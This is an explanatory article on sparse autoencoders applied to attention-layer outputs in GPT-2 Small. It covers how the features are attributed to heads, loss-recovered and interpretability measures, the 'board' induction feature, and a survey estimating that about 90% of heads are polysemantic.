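# Sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs of GPT-2 Small: what they found and how well it holds up

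## What does it mean to run a sparse autoencoder on an attention layer?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, piece by piece, how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. Much of this work uses GPT-2 Small, a language model of about 100 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019, because a single researcher with a rented graphics processor can inspect all of it. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) applies a tool called a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to the model's attention layers, the parts that carry information from one word to another. It reports that people can understand most of the patterns the SAEs pick out, that about nine in ten attention heads perform several unrelated tasks, and that the method explains a signal earlier researchers had located in the model but could not decipher.

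### What an attention head computes

GPT-2 Small splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keeps a list of 768 numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Twelve layers add to these numbers in turn. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part (a multilayer perceptron, a block of simple units called neurons). The MLP processes each token separately, so only attention moves information between tokens, always from earlier ones to later ones.

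Every attention layer in GPT-2 Small has 12 heads working side by side. Take the phrase "suspects, aged 16 to", after which "17" is a sensible guess. At the token "to", a head compares a query vector, computed from "to", with a key vector computed from each token so far. The comparison yields one weight per token. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, and together they form the head's attention pattern. The head also computes a value vector of 64 numbers for each token, and then averages the value vectors using the weights:

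$$\mathbf{z}_j(D) = \sum_{s} A_j(D,s)\,\mathbf{v}_j(s)$$

Here $j$ is the head, $D$ the current (destination) token, $s$ an earlier (source) token or the current one, $A_j$ the attention pattern and $\mathbf{v}_j$ the value vector. If most of the weight falls on "16", then $\mathbf{z}_j$ is mostly the value vector of "16". A final linear map, the output map, turns the 64 numbers in $\mathbf{z}_j$ into 768, which the layer adds to the residual stream of "to". Queries and keys determine how much weight each token gets, while values and the output map determine what information is copied from it. The SAE work on attention outputs deals almost entirely with the values and output map.

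### Why single units are hard to interpret

Studying such a network one component at a time is difficult because a single component can have several roles. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic, and a unit with a single role monosemantic. Attention heads can be polysemantic too. According to *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), successor heads, which take "Monday" to "Tuesday" and "1" to "2", also help with acronym completion, copying and greater-than comparisons.

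The usual explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, or combination of neurons. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. The small overlaps between these directions do little harm to the model as long as few concepts are present at once. But because each neuron takes part in many directions, researchers find individual neurons hard to interpret.

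A neuron can also come to respond to several kinds of text without superposition, as Bricken and colleagues show with a small calculation. Suppose a neuron can only be on or off, and text comes in four equally common kinds, each followed by its own distinctive token. If the neuron fires for one kind, the model predicts that kind's token perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of (3/4) ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two kinds, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two kinds.

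The premise that single units are the wrong thing to study is now in dispute for neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the classic examples of tangled neurons result from ordinary architectural faults and weak tools. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

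None of that makes the attention head a good unit of analysis. A further difficulty is attention superposition, in which one attention behaviour may be spread over several heads, none of which shows it clearly alone. The term is still loosely defined, and it is unclear, for instance, whether it covers several heads that do the same thing and simply add up. There is nonetheless growing evidence that behaviours do spread across heads. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, about a quarter of the attention units that the method learned spanned more than one head. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which decomposes a model's weights rather than its activations, reports that the resulting components in attention layers usually span more than one head.

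### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

If the meaningful units are directions, a researcher can search for them directly. An SAE does this with two steps. Its encoder takes an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ and computes a strength for every entry in a large dictionary:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}) + c_i\big)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training sets the vector $\mathbf{w}_i$ and the constants $\mathbf{b}$ and $c_i$. The decoder then rebuilds $\mathbf{x}$ by multiplying each of the dictionary's directions, which have length 1, by its strength and adding the results. A feature is one of these directions together with its strength.

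Training lowers the squared error of the reconstruction together with the sum of all the strengths (an L1 penalty). The method depends on the penalty because a dictionary with many more directions than $\mathbf{x}$ has numbers could rebuild $\mathbf{x}$ in endless ways, most of them meaningless. The penalty favours rebuilding it from a handful of directions, with the strengths of all the others at exactly zero. The objective doesn't measure whether the directions make sense to people. They tend to, but this is an empirical finding that researchers have to check again wherever they apply the method.

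Bricken and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer model, using 8 billion activations, and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features. They noted in passing that one could do the same with the outputs of attention heads.

### From a two-week sprint to a workshop paper

Connor Kissane and Robert Krzyzanowski tried this in a two-week sprint during the training phase of Neel Nanda's stream at MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, a mentoring programme for new researchers). Nanda proposed the idea, and he and Arthur Conmy supervised the work. The team started with GELU-2L, a two-layer model that Nanda had built for interpretability work, and posted the results on the Alignment Forum in January 2024. *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* followed on 3 February, a survey of every head in GPT-2 Small on 6 March, and a study of one well-known circuit on 21 June.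 *Attention Output SAEs* (Conmy, 2024) collects all four posts. The full paper appeared in June 2024, with Joseph Bloom as a fifth author, and Kissane and colleagues presented it at a mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML 2024, a machine-learning conference.

Because of this history, the feature that the team tested most closely, which fires when "board" should come next by induction, comes from GELU-2L, not GPT-2 Small.

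### What the SAE takes as input

An attention layer has several vectors that a sparse autoencoder could decompose. Kissane and colleagues took the $\mathbf{z}$ vectors of all the heads in a layer, before the output map, and joined them end to end. They call the result $\mathbf{z}_{\text{cat}}$, and in GPT-2 Small it has 12 × 64 = 768 numbers per token.

They used $\mathbf{z}_{\text{cat}}$ because each head keeps its own 64 slots there, whereas the layer's final output adds all the heads' contributions into one shared list that no longer shows which head supplied what. The final output also has 768 numbers and is only a linear map away, and they expected to find the same features in it. That expectation is reasonable but not guaranteed, since the output map stretches some directions and shrinks others, and so changes which reconstruction errors count as large. A separate SAE for each head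 would also have kept the heads apart, but it would have missed any feature that exists only as a combination of several heads' outputs, which is the kind of feature attention superposition predicts.

For each token the SAE then gives

$$\mathbf{z}_{\text{cat}} = \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{z}_{\text{cat}})\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}(\mathbf{z}_{\text{cat}})$$

where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $\mathbf{b}$ is a fixed offset and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ is whatever the SAE fails to rebuild. Because $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ is the remainder by definition, the equation holds exactly, however bad the SAE. This is handy for experiments. A researcher can put the right-hand side in place of the real activation without changing the model's behaviour, then delete one feature and measure the damage. It also means that something important can sit in $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$,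 out of sight, while every visible feature looks tidy.

The team trained one SAE for each of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers. Ten have dictionaries of 24,576 features, 32 times the length of the input, and those for layers 5 and 7 have 49,152. The training text was OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, cut into sequences of 128 tokens. GPT-2 Small can handle 1,024 tokens, but the SAEs could not learn features that depend on text more than 128 tokens back. Across all the models in the study, each SAE was trained on between hundreds of millions and billions of activations, which the team shuffled so that a training step did not draw on neighbouring stretches of one document. Training each SAE took only one night on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

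Some features stop firing early in training and never recover. The team dealt with these dead features mostly as Bricken and colleagues had, by periodically resetting them. After each reset, they cut the learning rate to a tenth and raised it back over the next 1,000 steps. *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* reports that, even with these resets, the share of dead features ranged from 5% in layer 4 to 84% in layer 11, which left roughly 3,900 of layer 11's 24,576 features working.

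### Which head does a feature belong to?

Since $\mathbf{z}_{\text{cat}}$ is 12 blocks of 64 numbers, so is every feature direction. The block for head $k$, written $\mathbf{d}_{i,k}$, is the part of the feature that the decoder rebuilds in that head's slots. Kissane and colleagues measure the length (norm) of each block and divide by the total:

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{d}_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_{j=1}^{12} \lVert \mathbf{d}_{i,j} \rVert}$$

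Suppose a feature has blocks of length 0.8 and 0.6 for two heads and 0 for the other ten. The lengths add up to 1.4, so the shares are 57%, 43% and 0%. A feature spread evenly over all 12 heads gives each 8.3%, which is the baseline for any share.

The shares are a rough guide and tend to understate how far one head dominates. If a unit-length direction has a block of length 0.9 for one head and equal small blocks for the other eleven, that head accounts for 81% of the direction's squared length. Its share by the formula is only 38%, because the eleven small lengths add up to about 1.45. The formula also ignores the output map, which may amplify one head's block more than another's before it reaches the residual stream. But the formula is fast, because it needs only the SAE's weights and no text. By sorting a layer's features by their share for one head, a researcher can quickly list what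 that head seems to do. The survey of all 144 heads is based on such lists.

### Which head and which word switched it on?

Direct feature attribution (DFA) starts from a particular piece of text and a particular feature that is active in it. Before the ReLU, the encoder only multiplies and adds. Leaving out the constant terms, the feature's activation at token $D$ is therefore a sum over heads, and because each $\mathbf{z}_j$ is itself a weighted sum of value vectors, it splits again over source tokens:

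$$f_i^{\text{pre}} = \sum_{j} \mathbf{w}_{i,j} \cdot \mathbf{z}_j(D) = \sum_{j}\sum_{s} A_j(D,s)\;\mathbf{w}_{i,j} \cdot \mathbf{v}_j(s)$$

where $\mathbf{w}_{i,j}$ is the block of the encoder vector that belongs to head $j$. For a ten-token text this is a table of 12 × 10 numbers. Adding across tokens gives each head's contribution, and adding across heads gives each token's. The ReLU might seem to spoil this, since it is not linear, but it passes positive numbers through unchanged. Whenever a feature is active, the split is exact.

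The two methods can give different results for the same feature because DFA uses the encoder and the weight shares use the decoder. DFA also varies from text to text, and some of its contributions are negative.

DFA is exact because it takes the attention pattern $A_j$ as given, or "freezes" it, but in the real model the pattern also depends on the text. For "aged 16 to", DFA can show that the information came from "16", but not why the head attended to "16" rather than "suspects". A token's contribution also doesn't predict what would happen without that token, because the weights must still add up to 1, so the head would spread its attention differently over the rest. Kissane and colleagues list the query and key computations among the things their work leaves largely unexplained.

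They also chain these attributions backwards through the model, which they call recursive DFA. The procedure starts with DFA by source token and picks a source. The value vector there is a linear function of that token's residual stream, provided one also freezes LayerNorm, a rescaling step before each layer. A second set of SAEs, which Bloom had trained on the residual stream, breaks that stream into features, and each feature splits into contributions from earlier layers. If an earlier layer is an attention layer, its own SAE supplies a new feature to start from. In "So Dave is a really good friend isn't", the strongest layer 10 attention feature at the final token draws mainly on "is" (0.52) and "friend" (0.31), and less on "Dave" (0.11). One of the residual stream features at "is" traces back to a layer 2 attention feature that fires just after "Dave", so information about Dave seems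 to reach the end of the sentence through "is". This attribution is far from complete, since the residual stream SAE's error term at "is" contributes more than any single feature. The procedure also has to stop at every MLP layer, because an MLP's output is not a linear function of its input, and in this example the largest contributor to the residual stream feature is the MLP in layer 5.

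## Are the features sparse, faithful and understandable?

Sparsity is the simplest of the three to measure. The usual measure is L0, the average number of features active on a token. For GPT-2 Small, Kissane and colleagues report L0 values from 3 to 21, depending on the layer. Each SAE describes 768 numbers with, on average, about twenty features or fewer from a dictionary of at least 24,576.

To measure faithfulness, they put the SAE's reconstruction in place of the real activation, without the error term, and see how much worse the model's predictions become. They track the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. Loss recovered puts the damage on a scale:

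$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{intact}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

Suppose the loss is 3.0 for the intact model, 3.5 with the layer's output set to zero, and 3.1 with the SAE in place. Zeroing adds 0.5 to the loss and the SAE adds 0.1, so the SAE recovers 0.4 of the 0.5, or 80%.

The table gives both measures for every SAE in the study, along with the share of live features that two raters found interpretable. Gemma-2B is a Google model with about 2 billion parameters.

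| Model and layer | L0 | Loss recovered | Interpretable | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 0 | 3 | 99% | 97% | 82.2–99.9% |
| GPT-2 Small, 1 | 20 | 78% | 87% | 69.3–96.2% |
| GPT-2 Small, 2 | 16 | 90% | 97% | 82.8–99.9% |
| GPT-2 Small, 3 | 15 | 84% | 77% | 57.7–90.1% |
| GPT-2 Small, 4 | 15 | 88% | 97% | 82.8–99.9% |
| GPT-2 Small, 5 | 20 | 85% | 80% | 61.4–92.3% |
| GPT-2 Small, 6 | 19 | 82% | 77% | 57.7–90.1% |
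| GPT-2 Small, 7 | 19 | 83% | 70% | 50.6–85.3% |
| GPT-2 Small, 8 | 20 | 76% | 60% | 40.6–77.3% |
| GPT-2 Small, 9 | 21 | 83% | 77% | 57.7–90.1% |
| GPT-2 Small, 10 | 16 | 85% | 80% | 61.4–92.3% |
| GPT-2 Small, 11 | 8 | 89% | 63% | 43.9–80.1% |
| GELU-2L, 1 | 12 | 87% | 83% | 65.3–94.4% |
| Gemma-2B, 6 | 90 | 75% | 66% | 47.2–82.7% |

Kissane and colleagues aimed for an L0 of about 20 while recovering 80% of the loss, close to what Bricken and colleagues had reached on MLP neurons. These goals conflict, because an SAE with more active features per token can reconstruct the activation more closely. The team thought they were probably far from the best achievable trade-off, and later work supports that. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues tested gated SAEs, which compute whether a feature is on separately from how strong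 it is. On the concatenated head outputs of layer 20 in Gemma-7B, an ordinary SAE needed 25 active features per token to recover 83% of the loss, while a gated SAE recovered 84% with 10.

### Why zero is a lenient yardstick

The 80% score depends heavily on how badly the model performs when the layer's output is set to zero, so it doesn't mean that the SAE captures 80% of what the layer does. An attention layer's average output need not be zero, and later layers have adapted to that average during training. Zeroing the output removes the average along with any information about the text, so an SAE's score rises when it restores the average, even though a fixed vector could have done the same.

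In the example above, suppose that replacing the output with its average over many texts gives a loss of 3.2. That average contains no information specific to the current text, yet it scores 60%. If we measure from 3.2 instead of 3.5, the SAE recovers only half of the loss. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers would prefer this baseline, or one that substitutes the output from a different text. They kept zero as the baseline so that their results would be comparable with those of Bricken and colleagues.

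In an extreme case, Rajamanoharan and colleagues list an attention SAE for layer 27 of Gemma-7B with an L0 of 0.0 and a loss recovered of 121%. An SAE with almost no active features outputs little more than its fixed offset, and here the model's loss was lower with that output than with the real activation. The researchers traced this to a mismatch between their text and the text Gemma had trained on. That mismatch makes the case unusual, but it shows that an SAE with nearly constant output can score 100% or more on loss recovered.

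The scale also becomes unstable when zeroing a layer barely changes the loss. Zeroing attention layer 13 of the same model raises the loss only from 2.5426 to 2.5566. One gated SAE there, with 13 active features, scores 77%, and another, with 28, scores 64%, although their losses differ by only 0.0018. Kissane and colleagues recommend recording the raw losses for reasons like this, but their own table has only percentages.

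Raw losses are also an imperfect measure, because an SAE with mediocre reconstructions can still have little effect on the loss. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released SAEs for every layer of two Gemma 2 models and reported the rise in loss directly. Their attention SAEs, which use concatenated head outputs as Kissane and colleagues' do, consistently raised the loss less than their residual stream SAEs, though both left roughly comparable fractions of their activations unexplained. Lieberum and colleagues' explanation is that one attention layer adds only a small part of the residual stream, so even a fairly large error in its output can have little effect on the loss. For GPT-2 Small, the loss figures show that the SAEs keep much of what matters for average prediction, but they don't guarantee that an SAE keeps what matters for a particular task. Several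 of the SAEs do poorly on indirect object identification.

### What thirty features per layer can show

For each SAE, two of the paper's authors reviewed between them 30 randomly chosen live features, meaning features that fired at least once in 100,000 inputs. For each feature, they looked at the 20 pieces of text that activated it most strongly, a random selection of weaker activations, the output tokens it promoted, and the source tokens and heads that contributed to it. To pass, a feature had to show a clear pattern in all 20 top examples and throughout the weaker ones. Kissane and colleagues call this a relatively high bar, but they expect some errors, since a rater may see a pattern that isn't there or miss an abstract one.

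With samples of only 30 features, the percentages for individual layers are imprecise. In layer 8, the raters judged 18 of the 30 features interpretable, which is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 40.6% to 77.3%. Kissane and colleagues note that a majority of live features were interpretable in every case. This is true of the samples, but the intervals for layers 8 and 11 and for Gemma-2B extend below 50%. Layers 0, 2 and 4 do look more interpretable than layers 8 and 11, since their intervals don't overlap, but most of the other differences between layers could be chance. The 80% average is more precise because it draws on about 360 features, with a sampling error of roughly four percentage points either way. That margin doesn't include errors in the raters' judgement.

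Leaving out dead features is reasonable because they contribute nothing to the reconstruction, but the percentage then covers only the live features. In layer 11, 84% of the dictionary is dead, so the 63% of live features that pass make up about 10% of the whole dictionary. The same calculation gives 92% for layer 4. Dead features may be a particular problem for attention outputs. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model from Meta, SAEs have more dead features where the activations vary in fewer directions, as the attention outputs did in every layer.

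The raters also knew what they were rating. Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran a blinded study that used five raters and 150 features for Pythia-2.8B, and seven raters and 192 features for Gemma-7B, including attention features from both models. The raters saw features in random order without knowing which SAE they came from, although a bug revealed which Gemma features were from attention layers. They found Gated and ordinary SAEs about equally interpretable. Lieberum and colleagues summarise a further study in which human raters again found little difference, this time between three SAE designs. Blinding makes such comparisons fairer, but it doesn't show what score a meaningless set of features would get.

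Two recent papers suggest that SAE features could score high for interpretability even when the model or part of the SAE is random. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, the features got automated interpretability scores similar to those for trained models. A likely reason is that even a random network turns the same word into similar numbers each time, so an SAE can find directions that fire on just one word or a few. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the model unchanged but fixed either the SAE's directions or its activation patterns at random values. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. On artificial data with known features,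 three of four SAE designs found only 7–9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

Neither result directly tests the ratings in GPT-2 Small. Careful people looking at source tokens and weak activations may well be more discerning than an automated score. But Kissane and colleagues did not rate a random control, so there is no baseline for their 80%. That figure is decent evidence that people can describe most live features, but much weaker evidence that the model computes with them.

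### The kinds of feature that turn up

Three families of features appeared in all the models. Induction features fire when a particular token should come next because it followed the current token earlier in the text. Local context features stay on for a short stretch with a clear end. One in GELU-2L fires inside questions that begin with "Which" and promotes the question mark. High-level context features, such as one for text about pets, can stay on for almost the whole passage. A single head can produce the pet feature by attending to earlier words like "dog" and "canine" and carrying that information forward. When the feature is strongly active, direct feature attribution assigns over 90% of its activation to such words.

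Other families turned up in GPT-2 Small but not in GELU-2L, though the team did not check every GELU-2L feature:

- Successor features in layer 9 promote the next item in a series, such as "17" after "16", and rely mostly on head 9.1.
- Duplicate token features in layer 3 fire on a repeated token. They draw on the token's previous appearance, whereas an induction feature draws on the token just after it.
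- Name mover features in the later layers promote a name that has already appeared.
- Suppression features in layer 10 do the reverse and make a token from earlier in the text less likely. Their main source is head 10.7.
- A layer 9 feature predicts "half" in phrases like "two and a half".

Earlier research had already described all of these behaviours except the last, often in the same heads. The agreement is reassuring, since the SAEs were trained without using that research. But the list is also skewed towards known behaviours, because people spot what they already know how to look for. The "half" feature is more of a discovery. It seems to need two conditions at once, a number followed by "and a", which is a kind of combination the team would have expected an MLP to handle.

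### The "board" feature

The "board" feature comes from the second layer of GELU-2L. In the text "blackboard: shared black", it fires on the second "black".

Kissane and colleagues tested whether the feature fires only on "board" induction by comparing its activations with a simple rule they wrote to detect that pattern. Strong activations almost always matched the rule. Weak ones included many false positives, though some of these were looser cases of induction that the rule had missed. Over a million tokens, the feature's strength had a moderate correlation of 0.50 with the rule, but a yes-or-no rule can't perfectly track a graded strength.

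They also looked for cases where the rule applied but the feature did not activate, and found 68 in a million tokens. After reading them all, they judged that "board" was clearly not the right prediction, often because induction more strongly favored a different token. This is plausible, but it amends the hypothesis after the fact to say that the feature fires on "board" induction unless another token is a better candidate.

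The attempts to refute the description are more persuasive. If the feature responded to induction in general, it would fire throughout a repeated sequence of random tokens, but it fired only where "board" was due next. If it simply meant that "board" was likely, it should fire after "the student ran her fingernails on a chalk", but it did so only when the team added "chalkboard" to the start of the sentence.

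The team then traced the feature's origins and effects. Over 10 million tokens, head 1.6, a known induction head, accounted for 94% of the variance in direct feature attribution by head. Most of the information came from earlier "board" tokens, and for activations above 5 the share exceeded 99.9%. The feature also depended on an earlier head, 0.2, which attends to the previous token, as the standard account of induction requires. When the team deleted the feature wherever it fired, 82% of the total increase in loss came from positions where "board" was the correct next token.

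Unlike the ratings, this evidence shows that the model uses the feature, not just which pattern in the text activates it. It is also an easy case, because the feature's meaning is a single word and the feature sits in the last layer of a tiny model, where it can act on the output almost directly.

### One rule or hundreds of features?

The "board" feature is one of many induction features. Kissane and colleagues searched GELU-2L's SAE for features with at least 60% of their decoder weight in head 1.6, and found 586, about 5% of the live features. For each one, they took the output token it promotes most and drew 200 texts containing that token. An induction feature should stay off before the token's first appearance and come on before later ones. They counted a feature as an induction feature if it came on in more than 60% of the places where it should. Of the 586 candidates, 450 passed,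 compared with 3 of 500 control features that had little weight in head 1.6. In a similar search based on head 6.9 in layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, 117 of 158 candidates passed and none of the controls did. The team calls the method crude, but the gap between candidates and controls is too large to be chance.

The model's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so an SAE would need roughly that many features to give each token its own induction feature. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) argues that the need for so many features comes from the SAE's design. An induction head follows one rule, which is to find what came after the current token last time and predict it again. Its output depends on the token it copies, so it ranges over many directions. Each SAE feature has only one direction, so the SAE has to split the rule into a feature for "board", a feature for "dash" and so on. The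 paper suggests that succession and copying might each be better understood as a single behaviour.

If they are right, the 450 features are fragments of one mechanism, and a count of interpretable features partly counts the same thing repeatedly. The individual features would still be real enough to be useful. We can delete "board" and see that the damage falls on "board" only because the SAE separates it from the rest. It is also not obvious how to put the fragments back together. In *Progress on Attention*, an informal Anthropic update from April 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues used a related method to group attention features by the heads that carry them. They had expected many small groups for simple associations and a few large ones for copying, but the sizes formed a smooth range with no natural dividing line.

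The same update is the closest thing to an outside replication. Jermyn and colleagues trained SAEs on attention outputs and again found them broadly interpretable, with both induction and succession features. They then added these features to attribution graphs, which trace how a model's internal features lead to a particular output. The added features helped show the layer and token at which attention had moved information, but they were only moderately useful, less than the team had expected. Many resembled features already in the graph or were easy to guess from them. For most purposes the team came to prefer multitoken transcoders, a related method that also shows what a feature responds to at the token the information comes from. The SAEs' remaining advantage was that they are easier to train.

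## Do nine in ten heads really have several unrelated jobs?

If people can understand most SAE features, they can use them to work out what each attention head does. Krzyzanowski tried this for all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small by ranking the layer's features by the share of their decoder weight in each head's slots, then looking for a common theme in the top ten. Only 14 heads had ten closely related features. From this, Kissane and colleagues estimate that about 90% of the heads are polysemantic.

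### What the survey found from layer to layer

In layers 0 to 3, most features were syntactic, such as those for a single token or a pair of adjacent tokens. The top six features of head 0.1 were all for variants of "of". From layer 4 onwards, more features were for grammatical structure, including families of related verbs. By layers 7 and 8, some heads had themes that depended on meaning. Eight of the ten features for head 7.9 involved giving reasons, in phrases like "of which" and "just because".

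Layer 9 had some of the most abstract features. For example, head 9.0 had features about things people do to their eyes and where someone's focus should be. Layer 10 still had complex themes, such as counterfactuals ("would have"), but layer 11 mostly made grammatical adjustments and completed common word pairs. The trend has exceptions, since single-token features and URL completions also appeared in late layers, and it depends on one person's judgment of what is abstract.

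Some heads had roles that were new to Kissane and colleagues. Each of head 8.1's ten features draws on an earlier preposition, such as "with" or "from", and makes the same preposition more likely to come next. They call the head a preposition mover.

The survey also recovered roles that earlier researchers had found by other means. All ten features of head 4.11 fitted its known role of attending to the previous token, all ten of head 6.9's were induction features, and eight of head 3.0's responded to duplicate tokens. Krzyzanowski mostly did not know beforehand which heads others had studied, so these matches are good evidence that the method picks up real behaviour. It did less well on some heads known to help with indirect object identification, whose top features did not reflect that role. The team suggests that the task is not those heads' main job, which is plausible, but the result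 would look the same if the method had missed the role.

### How 14 heads become 90%

If 14 of the 144 heads have one role, the other 130 make up 90.3%. Kissane and colleagues give the figure variously as "about", "over" and "at least" 90%, but their finer breakdown allows lower estimates. Another eight heads had related features with only one or two exceptions, and counting those as single-purpose lowers the polysemantic share to 84.7%. Four more heads had features in exactly two groups. These have more than one role, but two roles are much easier to understand than ten. Excluding them too leaves 81.9%.

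The survey counts a head as polysemantic if its ten features don't all belong together, even if each feature makes sense on its own. So none of these figures is a failure rate, although *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* cites the survey as a failed attempt to interpret more than 90% of heads.

### Is the estimate a lower bound?

Kissane and colleagues argue that the true share can only be higher. A single feature that doesn't fit shows that a head has a second role, and a head whose first ten features all fit may still have another role further down the list.

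Ten features per head is a small sample. If we divided the live features equally among the heads, each layer 4 head would have about 1,900 and each layer 11 head about 330. The ranking also favours features that depend mostly on one head, so it tends to miss roles that a head shares with others. Both points support the paper's argument.

But the argument depends on the annotator having read every feature correctly, and raters could not interpret about 20% of live features in the random samples. Suppose that every head had one role, and that each of its ten features had an independent 20% chance of looking out of place because the annotator misunderstood it. All ten would then look related in only 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of heads. That is about 15 heads, almost exactly the number the survey found. But about 82 heads would have one or two features that looked out of place, and the survey found only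 eight such heads. If the top ten features are roughly as readable as a random sample, misreading could explain some of the 130 polysemantic heads but not most of them.

An odd feature in a head's top ten may also come largely from another head. Even the feature most concentrated in head 7.9 has only a 49% share there, and the shares for head 1.8 are very low. For future surveys, the team recommends ranking features by variance explained, which is how much of the variation in a feature's activation over many texts comes from each head. This measure correlated with the decoder weights on the heads the team checked, but using it might have changed the top features for a few heads, such as 8.5.

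The hardest problem is deciding which features count as related. All ten features of head 5.10 track the topic of a text and promote words that suit it. Krzyzanowski labelled the head polysemantic because some of the topics are unrelated, though Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that it could be seen as a general "context" head. But head 8.1's features concern different prepositions and head 6.9's predict different tokens, and both heads are still listed as candidates for having a single role. The heads may have been treated differently partly because "preposition" and "induction" are familiar categories, while "the topic of the text" sounds too vague to be a role.

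Kissane and colleagues say they may have missed some single-role heads by failing to see the pattern. The true figure could therefore be lower than 90% as well as higher, which is hard to reconcile with calling the estimate a lower bound. Most heads in GPT-2 Small probably have several roles by the annotator's standard, but a standard that more readily grouped a head's behaviors into one role would give a smaller number.

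### Removing head 10.2

The team checked one head, 10.2, without using SAEs. Its top SAE features had suggested two unrelated roles. One was copying a digit from earlier in the text, such as the 8 in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8". The other was predicting the random-looking characters that follow a web address such as "pic.twitter.com/". The team wrote artificial texts for each task, removed each layer 10 head in turn, and measured the average change in loss. Removing head 10.2 changed the loss most on both tasks.

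This confirms that the model relies on one head for two tasks that have little in common on the surface. But it is only one of the 130 heads, and the team got messier results for others when they searched real web text for the behaviours they expected. Their initial guess was often too broad. For example, they guessed "succession" for a head that handled only successions of integers.

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that ablation can show that a head is important without showing what it does. Removing head 10.2 would have the same effect if the head did one general thing that helped with both digits and web addresses, rather than two unrelated jobs.

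### Several roles, or one role in several settings?

More recent work on a larger model gives an example of each. Luger and colleagues used a tool called HeadVis to study heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model. HeadVis shows where a head attends across many kinds of text, and uses features to break down why the head attends there and what it copies.

One was an early-layer head already known to compute the width of the current line of text by attending from one newline to a previous one. On ordinary text, the same head also links the parts of a year, such as "1" and "776", and of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". These three behaviours account for most of what it does. When Luger and colleagues plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along the directions in which they vary most, each behaviour formed its own cluster. They are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic,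 but say a more direct test would be to split it into three heads that together reproduce the original.

A second head looked just as varied at first. Earlier work had found that it picks out the right option in multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most strongly were such questions. Some were dialogue, where the head seemed to help identify what the model was about to mention again. But this time the plots showed one continuous cloud. The head always copied whatever it attended to, and it attended to content that the model had marked as relevant.

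To test whether these cases had anything in common, Luger and colleagues passed the feature for "correct answer" through the head's key weights, which help determine which tokens the head attends to. Other features for relevant content ended up close to it, even though they were almost unrelated to it in the residual stream. But in the line-width head, the nearest neighbours of a year feature were all about years. Their best guess is that the head with the "correct answer" feature has one general role, but they examined only a handful of examples and have no description of that role precise enough to test on every text.

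An annotator with ten SAE features would probably have called this second head polysemantic, because its outputs vary with whatever it copies. The outputs share a rule for where the head attends, but attention-output SAEs don't decompose that rule. The rule is easy to see for an ordinary induction head, because the repeated tokens are in the text. It can be much harder to see in the middle of a large model. Another head that Luger and colleagues studied attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an "a" earlier in the text, a link that would seem meaningless to anyone looking only at the tokens. An earlier head had written information about Zambia at that "a", and the head they were studying tends to link places that don't belong together. When they changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", its attention to the "a" dropped from 0.87 to 0.08.

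Other recent studies of head specialisation leave the same ambiguity. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) found that heads in translation models tend to have specific functions, but that some "general-purpose" heads help with several linguistic relations and language pairs. The paper suggests that these heads supply information useful for all of them, which would make them more like the answer-selection head than the line-width head. *Focusing on Language* (2025) identified the heads that matter most for each language and found that removing them hurts the model more than removing random heads. But it selected the top-scoring 2% of heads for each language, so it doesn't estimate how many heads are specialised, and a head that is vital for one language could also have other jobs.

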